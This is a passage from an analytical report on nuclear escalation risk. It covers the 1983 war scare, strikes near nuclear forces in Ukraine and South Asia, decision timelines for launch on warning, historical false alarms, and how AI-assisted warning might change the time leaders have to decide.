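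It is hard to say what ended the scare, but the Board dates the return of calm to the autumn of 1984. RYAN did not end it. The programme was built to find signs of attack and had no point at which it would report that the danger was over. According to Miles, it ran until late 1991, a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

### What these cases can prove

Neither the 1969 scare nor the 1983 scare ended in nuclear war, but two peaceful outcomes are weak evidence about the odds. If each scare had a 20 percent chance of causing nuclear war, there was still a 64 percent chance that both would end peacefully. The cases are also a biased sample, because historians write about the scares that leaked or that a defector described, and know much less about fears that a government kept secret or quietly corrected. Looking only at false alarms also leaves out 1941, when Stalin dismissed good warnings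 of a real attack. Partly because they remembered 1941, Soviet officers later preferred too many alarms to too few.

The surviving evidence on Able Archer comes from people who had reasons to distort it. Much of the original story comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, accused him of inventing it to improve his standing in the West. Soviet commanders had little to gain by admitting years later that a routine exercise had frightened them. The CIA (1997) judged the wider Soviet war scare closer to genuine fear than to propaganda, but Miles notes that its study relied on Gordievsky's published testimony for Moscow's reaction to the exercise.

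War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that only Eastern bloc sources can settle what the Soviets believed. That is a fair objection to relying on American intelligence, but records from Prague and East Berlin are not direct evidence of what Moscow believed, and the KGB's archives have never been generally open. The published American record has also shrunk. The National Security Archive reported in November 2025 that the State Department had removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's own account, from its official history.

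In 1989 Perroots asked what might have happened if American forces had responded to the Soviet alert with a precautionary alert of their own. Even fully open archives could not answer that question, because they can show what Soviet leaders thought of the exercise that took place, but not how they would have interpreted American aircraft loading real weapons a few hours later.

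## Reading surveillance and strikes near nuclear forces during a conventional war

During Able Archer, nobody was attacking nuclear forces, so a Soviet officer who suspected an attack had only indirect signs to go on. In a conventional war, a nuclear power may see missiles hit its radars and lose contact with its submarines. It then has to judge whether the enemy is trying to win the conventional war or preparing a disarming strike. Entanglement makes this difficult, because nuclear and conventional forces often share bases, sensors or communications, so an attack on one can hit the other.

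### How a conventional attack reaches nuclear forces

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment reports in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American forces that attacked a DF-26 unit to protect their ships could destroy nuclear missiles they had mistaken for conventional ones.

Apologising for an accidental strike on nuclear forces might not help. According to Acton, some Chinese strategists argue that the United States might destroy China's nuclear forces one by one and call each strike an accident. A leader who expected that tactic would have little reason to believe the United States when a strike really was accidental.

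*China's Nuclear Ambiguity and its Implications for India* (Bommakanti and Desai, 2021) presents four tests, taken from the analyst David Logan, of how mixed nuclear and conventional forces are. The tests are whether the two kinds of system are in the same area, answer to the same institutions, follow similar routines and use similar delivery systems.

Radars and satellites that watch for nuclear missiles can also help missile defences find incoming missiles in a conventional war. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls a strike on such a shared system an "incidental attack" when it is meant to weaken the enemy's conventional operations but also damages its nuclear command. Some Chinese strategists have proposed attacking American warning satellites so that more of China's conventional missiles get past regional defences. But China would also want to blind those satellites if it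 were about to use nuclear weapons, so Washington might not know whether such an attack was preparation for a nuclear strike.

New weapons may turn more of these sensors into targets in a conventional war. Satellites would probably be the best way to detect long-range hypersonic gliders, which ground radars would mostly miss. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, it would have a new reason to attack Russian satellites that had previously mattered only for nuclear war. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* suggests that China's military wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft for air and missile defence. Any warning sensor used for this purpose would become a more tempting target.

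A navy hunting submarines may be unable to tell one kind from another. In the 1980s the US Navy planned to send attack submarines into Soviet home waters early in a war. Supporters argued that threatening the missile submarines there would help in a conventional war, because Soviet attack submarines would have to stay and guard them. MIT political scientist Barry Posen had already warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a conventional war could push leaders into decisions they did not intend. In an interview with Filipoff, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, he said the Soviets might have seen the hunt as the start of a nuclear disarming strike. He also feared that the navy would press to move in during a crisis, before any war had started, because missile submarines are easiest to follow as they leave port.

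Even a navy trying to sink only attack submarines would probably sink some missile submarines. Suppose 20 attack submarines and 6 missile submarines are in the same waters, and the navy sinks 8 without being able to tell them apart. On average, about two of the 8 will be missile submarines, and there is only an 8 percent chance that none will be. Fewer missile submarines might be lost in practice, because they hide while attack submarines seek out enemy forces. Chance alone would sink 5 or more missile submarines less than 1 percent of the time, so losses that high would be hard to explain as bad luck. But the owner might not know which submarines it had lost, because a missile submarine on patrol rarely transmits.

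Surveillance is harder still to interpret, because a flight looking for an invasion and one looking for launchers can follow the same route and use the same cameras. CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* gives the example of the SkyGuardian, an American drone that can fly ordinary patrols but could also track a small country's mobile missiles. If North Korea believed that the United States could find and destroy its launchers, it might treat any American drone in its airspace as a threat to them, whatever the drone's mission. China similarly objects to an American missile defence radar in South Korea, which it fears could observe Chinese missile tests.

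### Whether leaders would recognise a limited aim

Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that a conventional war with the United States could give Chinese leaders good reason to fear for their nuclear force, and that the war itself would make them more pessimistic. They might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad option. Talmadge does not consider this likely, and in a later essay, republished by Al Majalla as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, she calls the risk "not high in absolute terms".

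Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* that leaders who fear losing their nuclear weapons do not have to use them. Such leaders can negotiate, surrender, hit back with conventional weapons or send their submarines to sea, all of which are better than starting a nuclear war with a country that can retaliate. Kroenig and Massa add that Soviet fighters fought nuclear-capable American bombers over Korea, and that India used nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999, without either conflict turning nuclear.

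This is a strong argument against expecting a deliberate nuclear attack on the United States, but a weaker one against expecting the steps that might come before it. Several alternatives Kroenig and Massa list, such as putting bombers on alert or moving mobile missiles, are things a rival would expect to see before a nuclear attack. A country that stores its warheads separately would also have to fit them to its missiles during the crisis, when Acton thinks its missile units could be especially vulnerable. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts could plausibly lead to accidents. They also concede that dual-use weapons have never been able to disarm a nuclear power, so the peaceful record they cite does not cover the case that worries Talmadge most.

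Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, replied to Talmadge in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that the chances of nuclear use were very small. He disputed her assumption that an American campaign would open with full-scale strikes on China. Wargames held in 2022 partly support a calmer view. *Wargame Report* (Prawdzik, 2023) describes teams playing China in a war over Taiwan who were confident they could retaliate because of the country's larger and more varied arsenal. But they also felt freer to make nuclear threats.

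The Russian contributors to the Carnegie Endowment volume on entanglement think politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they assume escalation is always deliberate. That assumption could also lead a government to look for a plan behind an accidental hit.

### A procedure for reading an act

An assessor who wants to know how the owner might interpret an attack or a surveillance flight can work through three steps:

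1. List the purposes it could plausibly serve, including a mistake.
2. For each purpose, work out what else would probably be happening at the same time.
3. Ask which of those things the owner could check before it had to decide.

The third step matters most when the owner already fears a disarming strike. Suppose an attack on a warning radar is five times as likely if the enemy is preparing such a strike than if it is not. A government that had put the chance of a strike at 0.1 percent should raise its estimate to about 0.5 percent, while one that had put it at 10 percent should raise it to 36 percent. In Schelling's model, when a surprise attack is worth nearly as much as peace (*h* of 0.9), any estimate above 10 percent justifies striking first.

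Suppose both governments look for wider preparations, which they would find 90 percent of the time before a real strike and 10 percent of the time in an ordinary war. If they find none, the frightened government's estimate should fall to about 6 percent, back below the limit, and the calm government's to about 1 in 1,800, lower than before the radar was hit. Finding no wider preparations can therefore outweigh the original alarm, but only if a government has time to look.

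### The attacks on Russian warning radars in 2024

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian stations that detect incoming nuclear missiles. In *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, Liang (2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. Images of the other station, at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory, showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) described the Armavir attack as apparently the first of its kind. To what extent the drones steered themselves has not been publicly established.

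The table applies the procedure to three possible purposes. The second and third columns are inferences about what Russia could have seen.

| Possible purpose | What else Russia would probably see | How quickly it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Helping Ukrainian missiles reach Crimea | Attacks on ordinary radars, then missile strikes in the area that Armavir covers | Within days, from its own losses |
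| Frightening Moscow or raising the cost of the war | Attacks on well-known targets of little military use | Over weeks, as a pattern formed |
| Preparing an American disarming strike | Attacks on many radars and satellites at once, and American submarines leaving port in unusual numbers | Almost at once for its own sensors, but more slowly for foreign ports |

Armavir partly fits the first purpose. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, calculates that the radar could probably detect some of the American-made ATACMS missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea. Ukraine struck Crimea with them the week after it hit the radar. However, the radar faced south and covered only a small part of the war zone, and the missiles had already been getting through Russian defenses. Orsk was too far away to help Russia's operations in Ukraine. A Ukrainian intelligence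 source told Reuters that both stations monitored Ukrainian forces, but an American official told the Washington Post that neither had supported Russia's war.

Orsk therefore weakens the first explanation without adding much to the third. An attacker planning a surprise would be unlikely to hit two south-facing radars several days apart and leave the rest of the network working. Acton thinks the attacks did little harm to the network as a whole. He was more worried that Russia would expect further attacks, or would think that Washington had ordered them. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, suggested that the United States might have directed them. According to Liang, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and blamed Washington for not preventing them. Washington had by then complained to Ukraine. That should have reassured Moscow a little, though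 a suspicious observer could see the complaint as a cover story.

Attacks on ordinary military radars have since become common. In *A Ukrainian Hornet drone hit a Russian radar*, Stanovych (2026) describes a strike 120 km behind the front that was part of a campaign to strip Russian forces of radar. The target was probably a $100 million Nebo-M. The more often such strikes happen, the less Russia can infer from losing a radar that also has a nuclear role.

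### The attack on Russian bomber bases in 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases in Russia with small drones it had smuggled in by truck. One base, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10, while Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire. The security service said that operators steered the drones remotely, and that if a drone lost its signal, software flew it along a planned route.

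These bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had used them for years to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. This gave Ukraine an obvious conventional reason to attack them, so Russia could explain the attack without assuming it was part of an American first strike. The attack did not hit Russia's silos, mobile launchers or missile submarines, which carry most of its long-range warheads. Russia responded with heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukraine, which it called retaliation. The White House said that Ukraine had not told President Trump in advance about its attack on the bombers.

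Strikes on Russian airfields have continued. In October 2026 Ukraine's navy said that it had destroyed six Su-34M fighter-bombers at Borisoglebsk, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Says Missile Strike Destroyed 6 Russian Warplanes at Voronezh Airfield* (2026). But fighter-bombers are not part of Russia's long-range nuclear force, so we can infer little from that strike about how Moscow would react to losing more of that force. The method used in June 2025 is more worrying than the number of aircraft lost, because mobile launchers in garrison are also soft targets in known places, and drones that take off from a truck outside the fence give almost no warning.

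### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked what it called militant camps in Pakistan, and within days both countries were using large numbers of drones. On 10 May Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Another, at Sargodha, is near the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts have long suspected that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons.

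Whether India meant to threaten Pakistan's nuclear force is disputed. Nur Khan is a major base for transport aircraft, so it was a reasonable conventional target. A senior Indian air force officer denied that India had hit the Kirana Hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear site. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure. It says that India did launch "such an attack" in 2025, but it does not name the weapon or the target. The best-documented autonomy in the conflict was in India's Harop drones, which can circle and then home in on a radar's signal. India said it was attacking air defence radars. Missiles did the main damage at the air bases.

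Pakistan fired conventional weapons at Indian bases. It also announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but its defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. The announcement may have been a nuclear signal to foreign governments as much as to India. A ceasefire began the same day. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had about 30 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody could complete the third step of the procedure in that time.

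### What the restraint proves

In all three cases, a nuclear power lost something connected to its nuclear forces, or had missiles land close to them, and did not use nuclear weapons. That counts against the idea that any hit on a shared system will cause panic. Acton had argued that America's past use of dual-use cruise missiles near Russia proved little, because the United States was not at war with Russia. The cases from 2024 and 2025 partly answer that objection, because the targets belonged to nuclear powers that were at war.

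But Russia's restraint cannot settle Acton's argument with Kroenig and Massa, because both sides expected it. Acton wrote at the time that nuclear use would be a disproportionate and unlikely response to the radar attacks. He thought Russia might make nuclear threats or raise its alert level instead, and outsiders might not learn of a brief or partial alert.

The attacker's identity also matters. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could fear a disarming strike only if it thought the United States was behind the attacks. India does have nuclear weapons, which makes the 2025 conflict a harder test, but the fighting lasted only four days. None of these attacks came close to destroying most of a retaliatory force. A government that tolerates the loss of a tenth of its weapons might act differently after losing half, particularly if losses were still mounting. If each attack passed without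 escalation, an attacker could wrongly conclude that such targets were safe to hit and continue until the total damage provoked a stronger response.

### Why drones are harder to read

Unlike a crewed aircraft, a drone that strays near a missile base has no pilot on board who can answer a radio call or be questioned if it comes down. The owner of the base may have nobody to ask, and cannot easily tell whether a commander ordered the flight, software chose the route while searching for something, or the navigation failed. The place where a drone took off does not reveal who sent it either, as the trucks in Russia showed. The Naval Submarine League points out that an underwater drone following a submarine might carry a weapon or might only report the submarine's position. The crew would have trouble telling which.

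Faults alone will produce some alarming incidents. Suppose a country operates 200 drones near a rival. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of straying because of a fault, and 1 stray in 20 ends up near a nuclear site. In a 30-day crisis, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one drone will stray near a nuclear site. The chance that independent faults will send two there on the same day during the crisis is under 0.2 percent, so a rival that sees two in one day might reasonably conclude that they were sent deliberately. But drones of the same type usually run the same software, and one bad update or one jammed navigation signal could send several off course together and make them look coordinated.

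Hersman, Younis, Farabaugh and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, want autonomous surveillance systems that can obey limits on where and when they operate, and that a government can publicly acknowledge as its own if necessary. Such limits would reassure the owner of a nuclear site only if it knew about them and believed the systems would obey them. They also warn that the risk of an enemy deceiving or taking over such systems is poorly understood. If that happened, a government might sincerely deny sending a drone that was its own.

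The absence of a crew can also make escalation less likely. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike and said that a pilot on board would have made a big difference. A country that finds a drone near its missiles can destroy it without killing anyone, and the drone's owner may choose not to retaliate. But if the drone was watching mobile launchers, its owner also loses sight of them and might take the shootdown as a sign that they were about to move or fire.

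## Counting the minutes between a warning and a decision

Pakistani officers reportedly had about 30 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan was nuclear. Leaders facing missiles from another continent have more time, but they lose much of it finding out what is happening and getting an order to the launch crews. The decision window is the time left for them to decide after sensors report an attack and before it lands.

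### A budget for the United States

Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, gives a schedule for a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive. Blair was once a launch officer for Minuteman missiles. Counting from the Russian launch, the steps are:

- **Minute 1:** satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rising missiles and alert several command centres at once.
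- **Minute 4:** warning teams report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat. They work at Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks.
- **Minutes 4 to 9:** if confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach.
- **Minutes 9 to 10:** an officer briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and how many civilians each would kill.
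- **Minutes 10 to 15:** ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack and update the likely targets.
- **Minutes 10 to 17:** the president hears updates and deliberates.

The order then has to reach the missiles. According to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), checking the president's identity code takes a few seconds, preparing and sending the order takes a couple of minutes, and the crews need a little over a minute to finish their checklist. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. If the order came at minute 17, they would have launched by minute 22, eight minutes before the Russian warheads landed.

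The United States requires warning from two independent kinds of sensor, which Hays (2026) describes in *On the Precipice* as a way to reduce false alarms. But on Blair's schedule, the president's first briefing ends just as the radars begin to detect the missiles, so the president would start deliberating on satellite evidence alone.

Missiles from a submarine off the American coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. The table shows this case, assuming the warning and briefing take as long as before and American missiles need five minutes to launch after the order.

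| | Intercontinental missile, 30 minutes | Submarine missile, 15 minutes | Submarine missile, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing ends | Minute 10 | Minute 10 | Minute 10 |
| Latest order that saves the silo missiles | Minute 25 | Minute 10 | Minute 5 |
| Time to decide | 15 minutes | None | None, and the briefing ends 5 minutes too late |

If staff reached the president in two minutes and cut the briefing to 30 seconds, which Blair thinks can happen, the president would have three and a half minutes to decide in the middle case. The silos are also farther inland than Washington, so the first warheads might kill the president before any reached the missiles. Blair adds that cruise missiles fired from coastal waters might arrive without warning.

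At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told William Odom, a White House military aide, that a radar had detected a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### Which figures are official

The current timetable is secret, but some older official figures are public. In 1961 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told a senator that 15 minutes of radar warning would be enough to assess an attack, consult the president and launch the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. Satellites later extended the warning of an intercontinental attack to between 25 and 30 minutes. A 1981 Pentagon study of an attack by submarines, which National Security Archive (2019) published, gave the shortest of these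 times: three and a half minutes between the first missile leaving the water and attacks on the command system. The study found that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough".

Figures for how long the president would have to decide are less official. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, gave a range of three to seven minutes. Blair said six minutes or less in 2018, while The Japan Times (2017) reported him saying at most ten. These figures may be for different attacks or may be counted from different steps.

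Even the time needed to launch a missile is disputed. A Cold War study by the defence contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed crews 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out an order, but Blair, who had done the job, said they needed three at most. A 1975 RAND report estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Using seven minutes instead of five would shorten every window in the table by two minutes.

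### Why a threatened force makes launch on warning attractive

A country that launches on warning does not need its silos to survive. In the earlier example, an attack with a 96 percent chance of destroying each of 100 silos leaves about four missiles. If the country has already launched all 100, the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. In that case, according to the McDonnell Douglas study, "the accuracy of the Soviet ICBMs will be unimportant." Launch on warning is also cheaper than building submarines or new shelters, and an attacker who suspects a country will do it has less reason to try a surprise attack.

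American officials adopted launch on warning for these reasons, though many disliked it. McNamara reportedly said in the early 1960s that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to avoid doing so. In 1970 Nitze, already worried about America's silos, called the option "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis but thought Washington might be forced into it if the silos became vulnerable. The objection in a 1978 Pentagon study was that a president could decide in a few minutes but should not have to. The option nevertheless entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979, two days before Odom's phone call.

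The danger is false alarms. According to a White House paper from early in the Nixon administration, the new warning satellites would produce about one false alarm a year. If a real attack came once in a thousand years, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. If a second, independent sensor confirmed every real attack and only one in 10,000 false alarms, about ten out of every eleven confirmed alarms would be genuine. But a government with only a few minutes to decide may have to act before the second sensor's result arrives.

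The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning without saying whether it would. President Reagan's policy was to leave Moscow uncertain and not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", and Hays describes much the same deliberate ambiguity today. The National Security Archive judges from remarks Vladimir Putin made in October 2018 that Russia probably has such a posture too. Soviet plans are less clear. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the country's sensors improved, while Podvig argues that the Soviet Union had no such posture.

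### China's early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon believes China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", a practice similar to launch on warning. Breaking Defense quotes the Pentagon as saying that the missiles in more than 100 of China's new silos are "very likely intended to support" this. According to Korda, the Pentagon also thinks China's large ground radars can probably check warnings from its satellites. If so, China could confirm an attack in much the same way as the United States and Russia.

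China has confirmed only part of this. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that a Chinese government paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the things China is improving, but does not confirm a plan to launch on warning. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists had also been unable to confirm from commercial satellite images that China had loaded more than 100 silos, though the Pentagon may have other sources. There is therefore stronger evidence that China is acquiring the equipment than that its leaders have decided how they would use it.

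Chinese leaders might have little time to act on a warning. The Pentagon estimates that an alert would take the first three or four minutes, leaving about 26 before an intercontinental missile arrived. But Pimpale estimates that a missile fired from a submarine near the coast would arrive in under 10 minutes, which would leave six or seven at most, even if satellites detected it just as fast. If Chinese missiles also needed five minutes to launch after an order, the leaders would have at most one or two minutes to decide. Launch on warning could therefore help China against American silo missiles but still fail against submarine missiles, which have become much more accurate.

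### The simulated attack of November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD and two Pentagon command centres showed a huge Soviet attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellites had failed to confirm any missiles. Radar stations had not detected an attack either.

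Software that simulated an attack was being used to test the computers, and it somehow got onto the live displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly. It is also unclear how much the political climate helped people doubt the warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes people's scepticism to low tension, but the National Security Archive describes relations with Moscow as already difficult.

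The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. In Gates's account, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The time of day fits June better, because that alarm began in the middle of the night, while the November one began in the morning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. But Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which fit November.

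### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command centres to check that the lines were working. The number of incoming missiles in these messages was supposed to be zero. In June 1980 a chip worth 46 cents apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed on 3 June:

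| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 02:31 | The display at Strategic Air Command shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon calls a conference to discuss the warning |
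| 02:49 | The Pentagon raises it to a more serious conference, although the command posts already believe the data are wrong |
| 02:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 02:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

NORAD correctly concluded after three minutes that there was no threat, but the alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. At one point a Pentagon display apparently showed that 220 missiles had already landed. According to a Senate report, the more serious conference was a way to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction finds this explanation too generous and raises the question of why nobody ended the episode much earlier.

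Three days later NORAD was trying to reproduce the error when it happened again. The conference ended after four minutes this time, but Strategic Air Command again started its bombers' engines and took 17 minutes to end its alert. A chip fault that only inserts twos does not explain why one display showed six missiles on 6 June, or why another had shown 9,000 in late May. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, also told President Carter that engineers could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

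### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union had just brought its warning satellites into service when one reported an American missile launch shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Four more reports followed. Stanislav Petrov, the officer checking the warnings, correctly judged these to be false alarms, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds over the missile fields in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. The satellite viewed those fields from a low angle to avoid glare, but near the autumn equinox this angle lined it up with the sun.

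The satellites were meant to extend Soviet warning from about 15 minutes to about 30. Petrov therefore had up to 15 minutes before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack, though his superiors were already asking for information. His reasoning depended on how few missiles appeared, so it would not have helped with the American alarms, which showed hundreds or thousands.

How close the world came to war is disputed. Horowitz probably overstates Petrov's influence when he writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petrov could not order a launch, and at least three command centres stood between him and anyone who could. Soviet leaders also appear to have planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before firing. But Petrov could not be sure what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning, and the alarm may have reached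 the General Staff automatically.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Its early path looked to Russian radar operators like that of a missile from an American submarine. They had reason to worry about even one missile, because a warhead exploding at high altitude could blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

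Common accounts say that Russian officers took about eight minutes to rule out an attack, when a missile from those waters might reach Moscow in 10 to 15. They could tell from the rocket's path that it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some accounts treat this as the closest Russia came to launching by mistake. Sceptics suspect that Yeltsin dramatised a warning that his officers had handled properly, at a time when the war in Chechnya was going badly. This alarm differed from the other three because the radar had correctly detected a real rocket, and the mistake was about what the rocket was for.

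### How machine speed changes the budget

Faster analysis could give leaders more time. Horowitz suggests that software that recognises a launch sooner would let them reason more carefully instead of reacting on instinct. Hays thinks clearer warning data could allow longer discussions among more people. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the Pentagon announced plans in 2026 for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. The time faster analysis can save is limited, however. On Blair's schedule, the warning teams report only three minutes after detection, and reaching people takes another five. Software also can't help a radar detect a missile before it rises above the radar's horizon.

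Hays notes that submarine-launched, regional and hypersonic missiles may give only minutes of warning. If an attack takes 15 minutes instead of 30, the defender loses far more time than AI could save. Planning is also getting faster. Agahi reports that AI greatly shortened the time American forces needed to choose targets in the 2026 war against Iran. A country that relies on mobile launchers could fear that a rival would now hit them sooner after spotting them.

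AI could also speed up the conventional war, so that leaders have to decide sooner whether to use nuclear weapons. If an enemy destroyed 5 percent of a country's remaining air defences each day, the country would lose half of them in about two weeks. At 20 percent a day, it would lose half in just over three days, leaving much less time for diplomacy or for working out whether the enemy is targeting the nuclear force. Horowitz thinks fear of losing this quickly could push governments towards launch on warning, or towards letting commanders fire without further approval. But he points out that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, and that losing quickly does not by itself destroy their ability to retaliate.

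### Who would get two saved minutes

Suppose AI lets the American warning teams report at minute 2 instead of minute 4. The table applies this to Blair's schedule, in which the president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17.

| What happens to the two minutes | Deliberation starts | Order due | Time to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Minute 10 | Minute 17 | 7 minutes |
| The president gets them | Minute 8 | Minute 17 | 9 minutes |
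| Staff add another check or wait for more advisers | Minute 10 | Minute 17 | 7 minutes |
| Planners bring the deadline forward | Minute 8 | Minute 15 | 7 minutes |

Another check might help more than two extra minutes to think. Blair reports that key advisers have often failed to join emergency conferences in time, sometimes leaving the president with only the head of Strategic Command. An earlier deadline would do more harm than it appears to, because radar data arrive between minutes 10 and 15. The president would lose two minutes near the end, when the evidence is best, and gain two at the beginning, when only satellite data are available.

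Past practice suggests that leaders would not automatically get the extra time. In June 1980 NORAD knew within three minutes that there was no attack, and faster analysis could hardly have shortened the half-hour that followed. Blair cites General Lee Butler, who once commanded America's strategic nuclear forces, as saying that the military designed its procedures to push presidents to fire before the first enemy warhead arrived. Officials could also use earlier detection to notify the president earlier, on weaker evidence. Blair thinks this has already happened, because presidents have been notified of ambiguous missile launches several times, while by his account even the most serious false alarms of the Cold War did not reach the president.

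Saving two minutes would help most when time is shortest. In the 15-minute submarine attack, it would give the president two minutes to decide instead of none. That is enough time to learn from a warning officer that the radar and satellite data conflict, but hardly enough to find out why.

### A force that can wait

A government whose force is sure to survive does not need to decide before the warheads land. Blair notes that American submarines can wait months for an order. They would take about 15 minutes to fire after receiving one, three times as long as the silo missiles, but the delay would not matter if nobody could find them. A president could let the deadline for launching the silo missiles pass and see whether any warheads arrived. The 1975 RAND report similarly concluded that the survival of the silo missiles was not important enough to require a decision to launch under attack.

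Blair's main objection was that the command system would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, even though the submarines would survive. A president who waited might have weapons but no way to order their use. From Eisenhower to Reagan, presidents dealt with this by letting senior commanders order retaliation if the leadership was out of action and an enemy had clearly used nuclear weapons. That reduced the pressure to launch on warning but increased the risk of a launch the president did not want. According to Blair, President Clinton quietly withdrew most of this authority around 1993.

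Few other nuclear powers have as many hidden submarines as the United States, so waiting may be risky for them. But if a government's submarines are safe and its leaders believe that a rival is following all of them, they will think they have minutes to decide when they have weeks. Learning that the submarines are safe would give them far more time than the minute or two gained from a faster warning system, provided their orders could still get through.

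## Judging AI used in attack warning, in advice and in automatic retaliation

Leaders with a few minutes to judge an alarm need to know how likely it is to be real. The answer depends partly on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, just as it does when they interpret the loss of a warning radar in a conventional war. A frightened government and a calm one can therefore interpret the same alarm from the same AI differently.

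### What an alarm is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day, before any alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

If *p* is one in a million, a million days would include about one real attack and 1,000 false alarms, so each alarm has about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. The table shows how this chance changes with greater fear of attack, and with a second sensor that has the same error rates.

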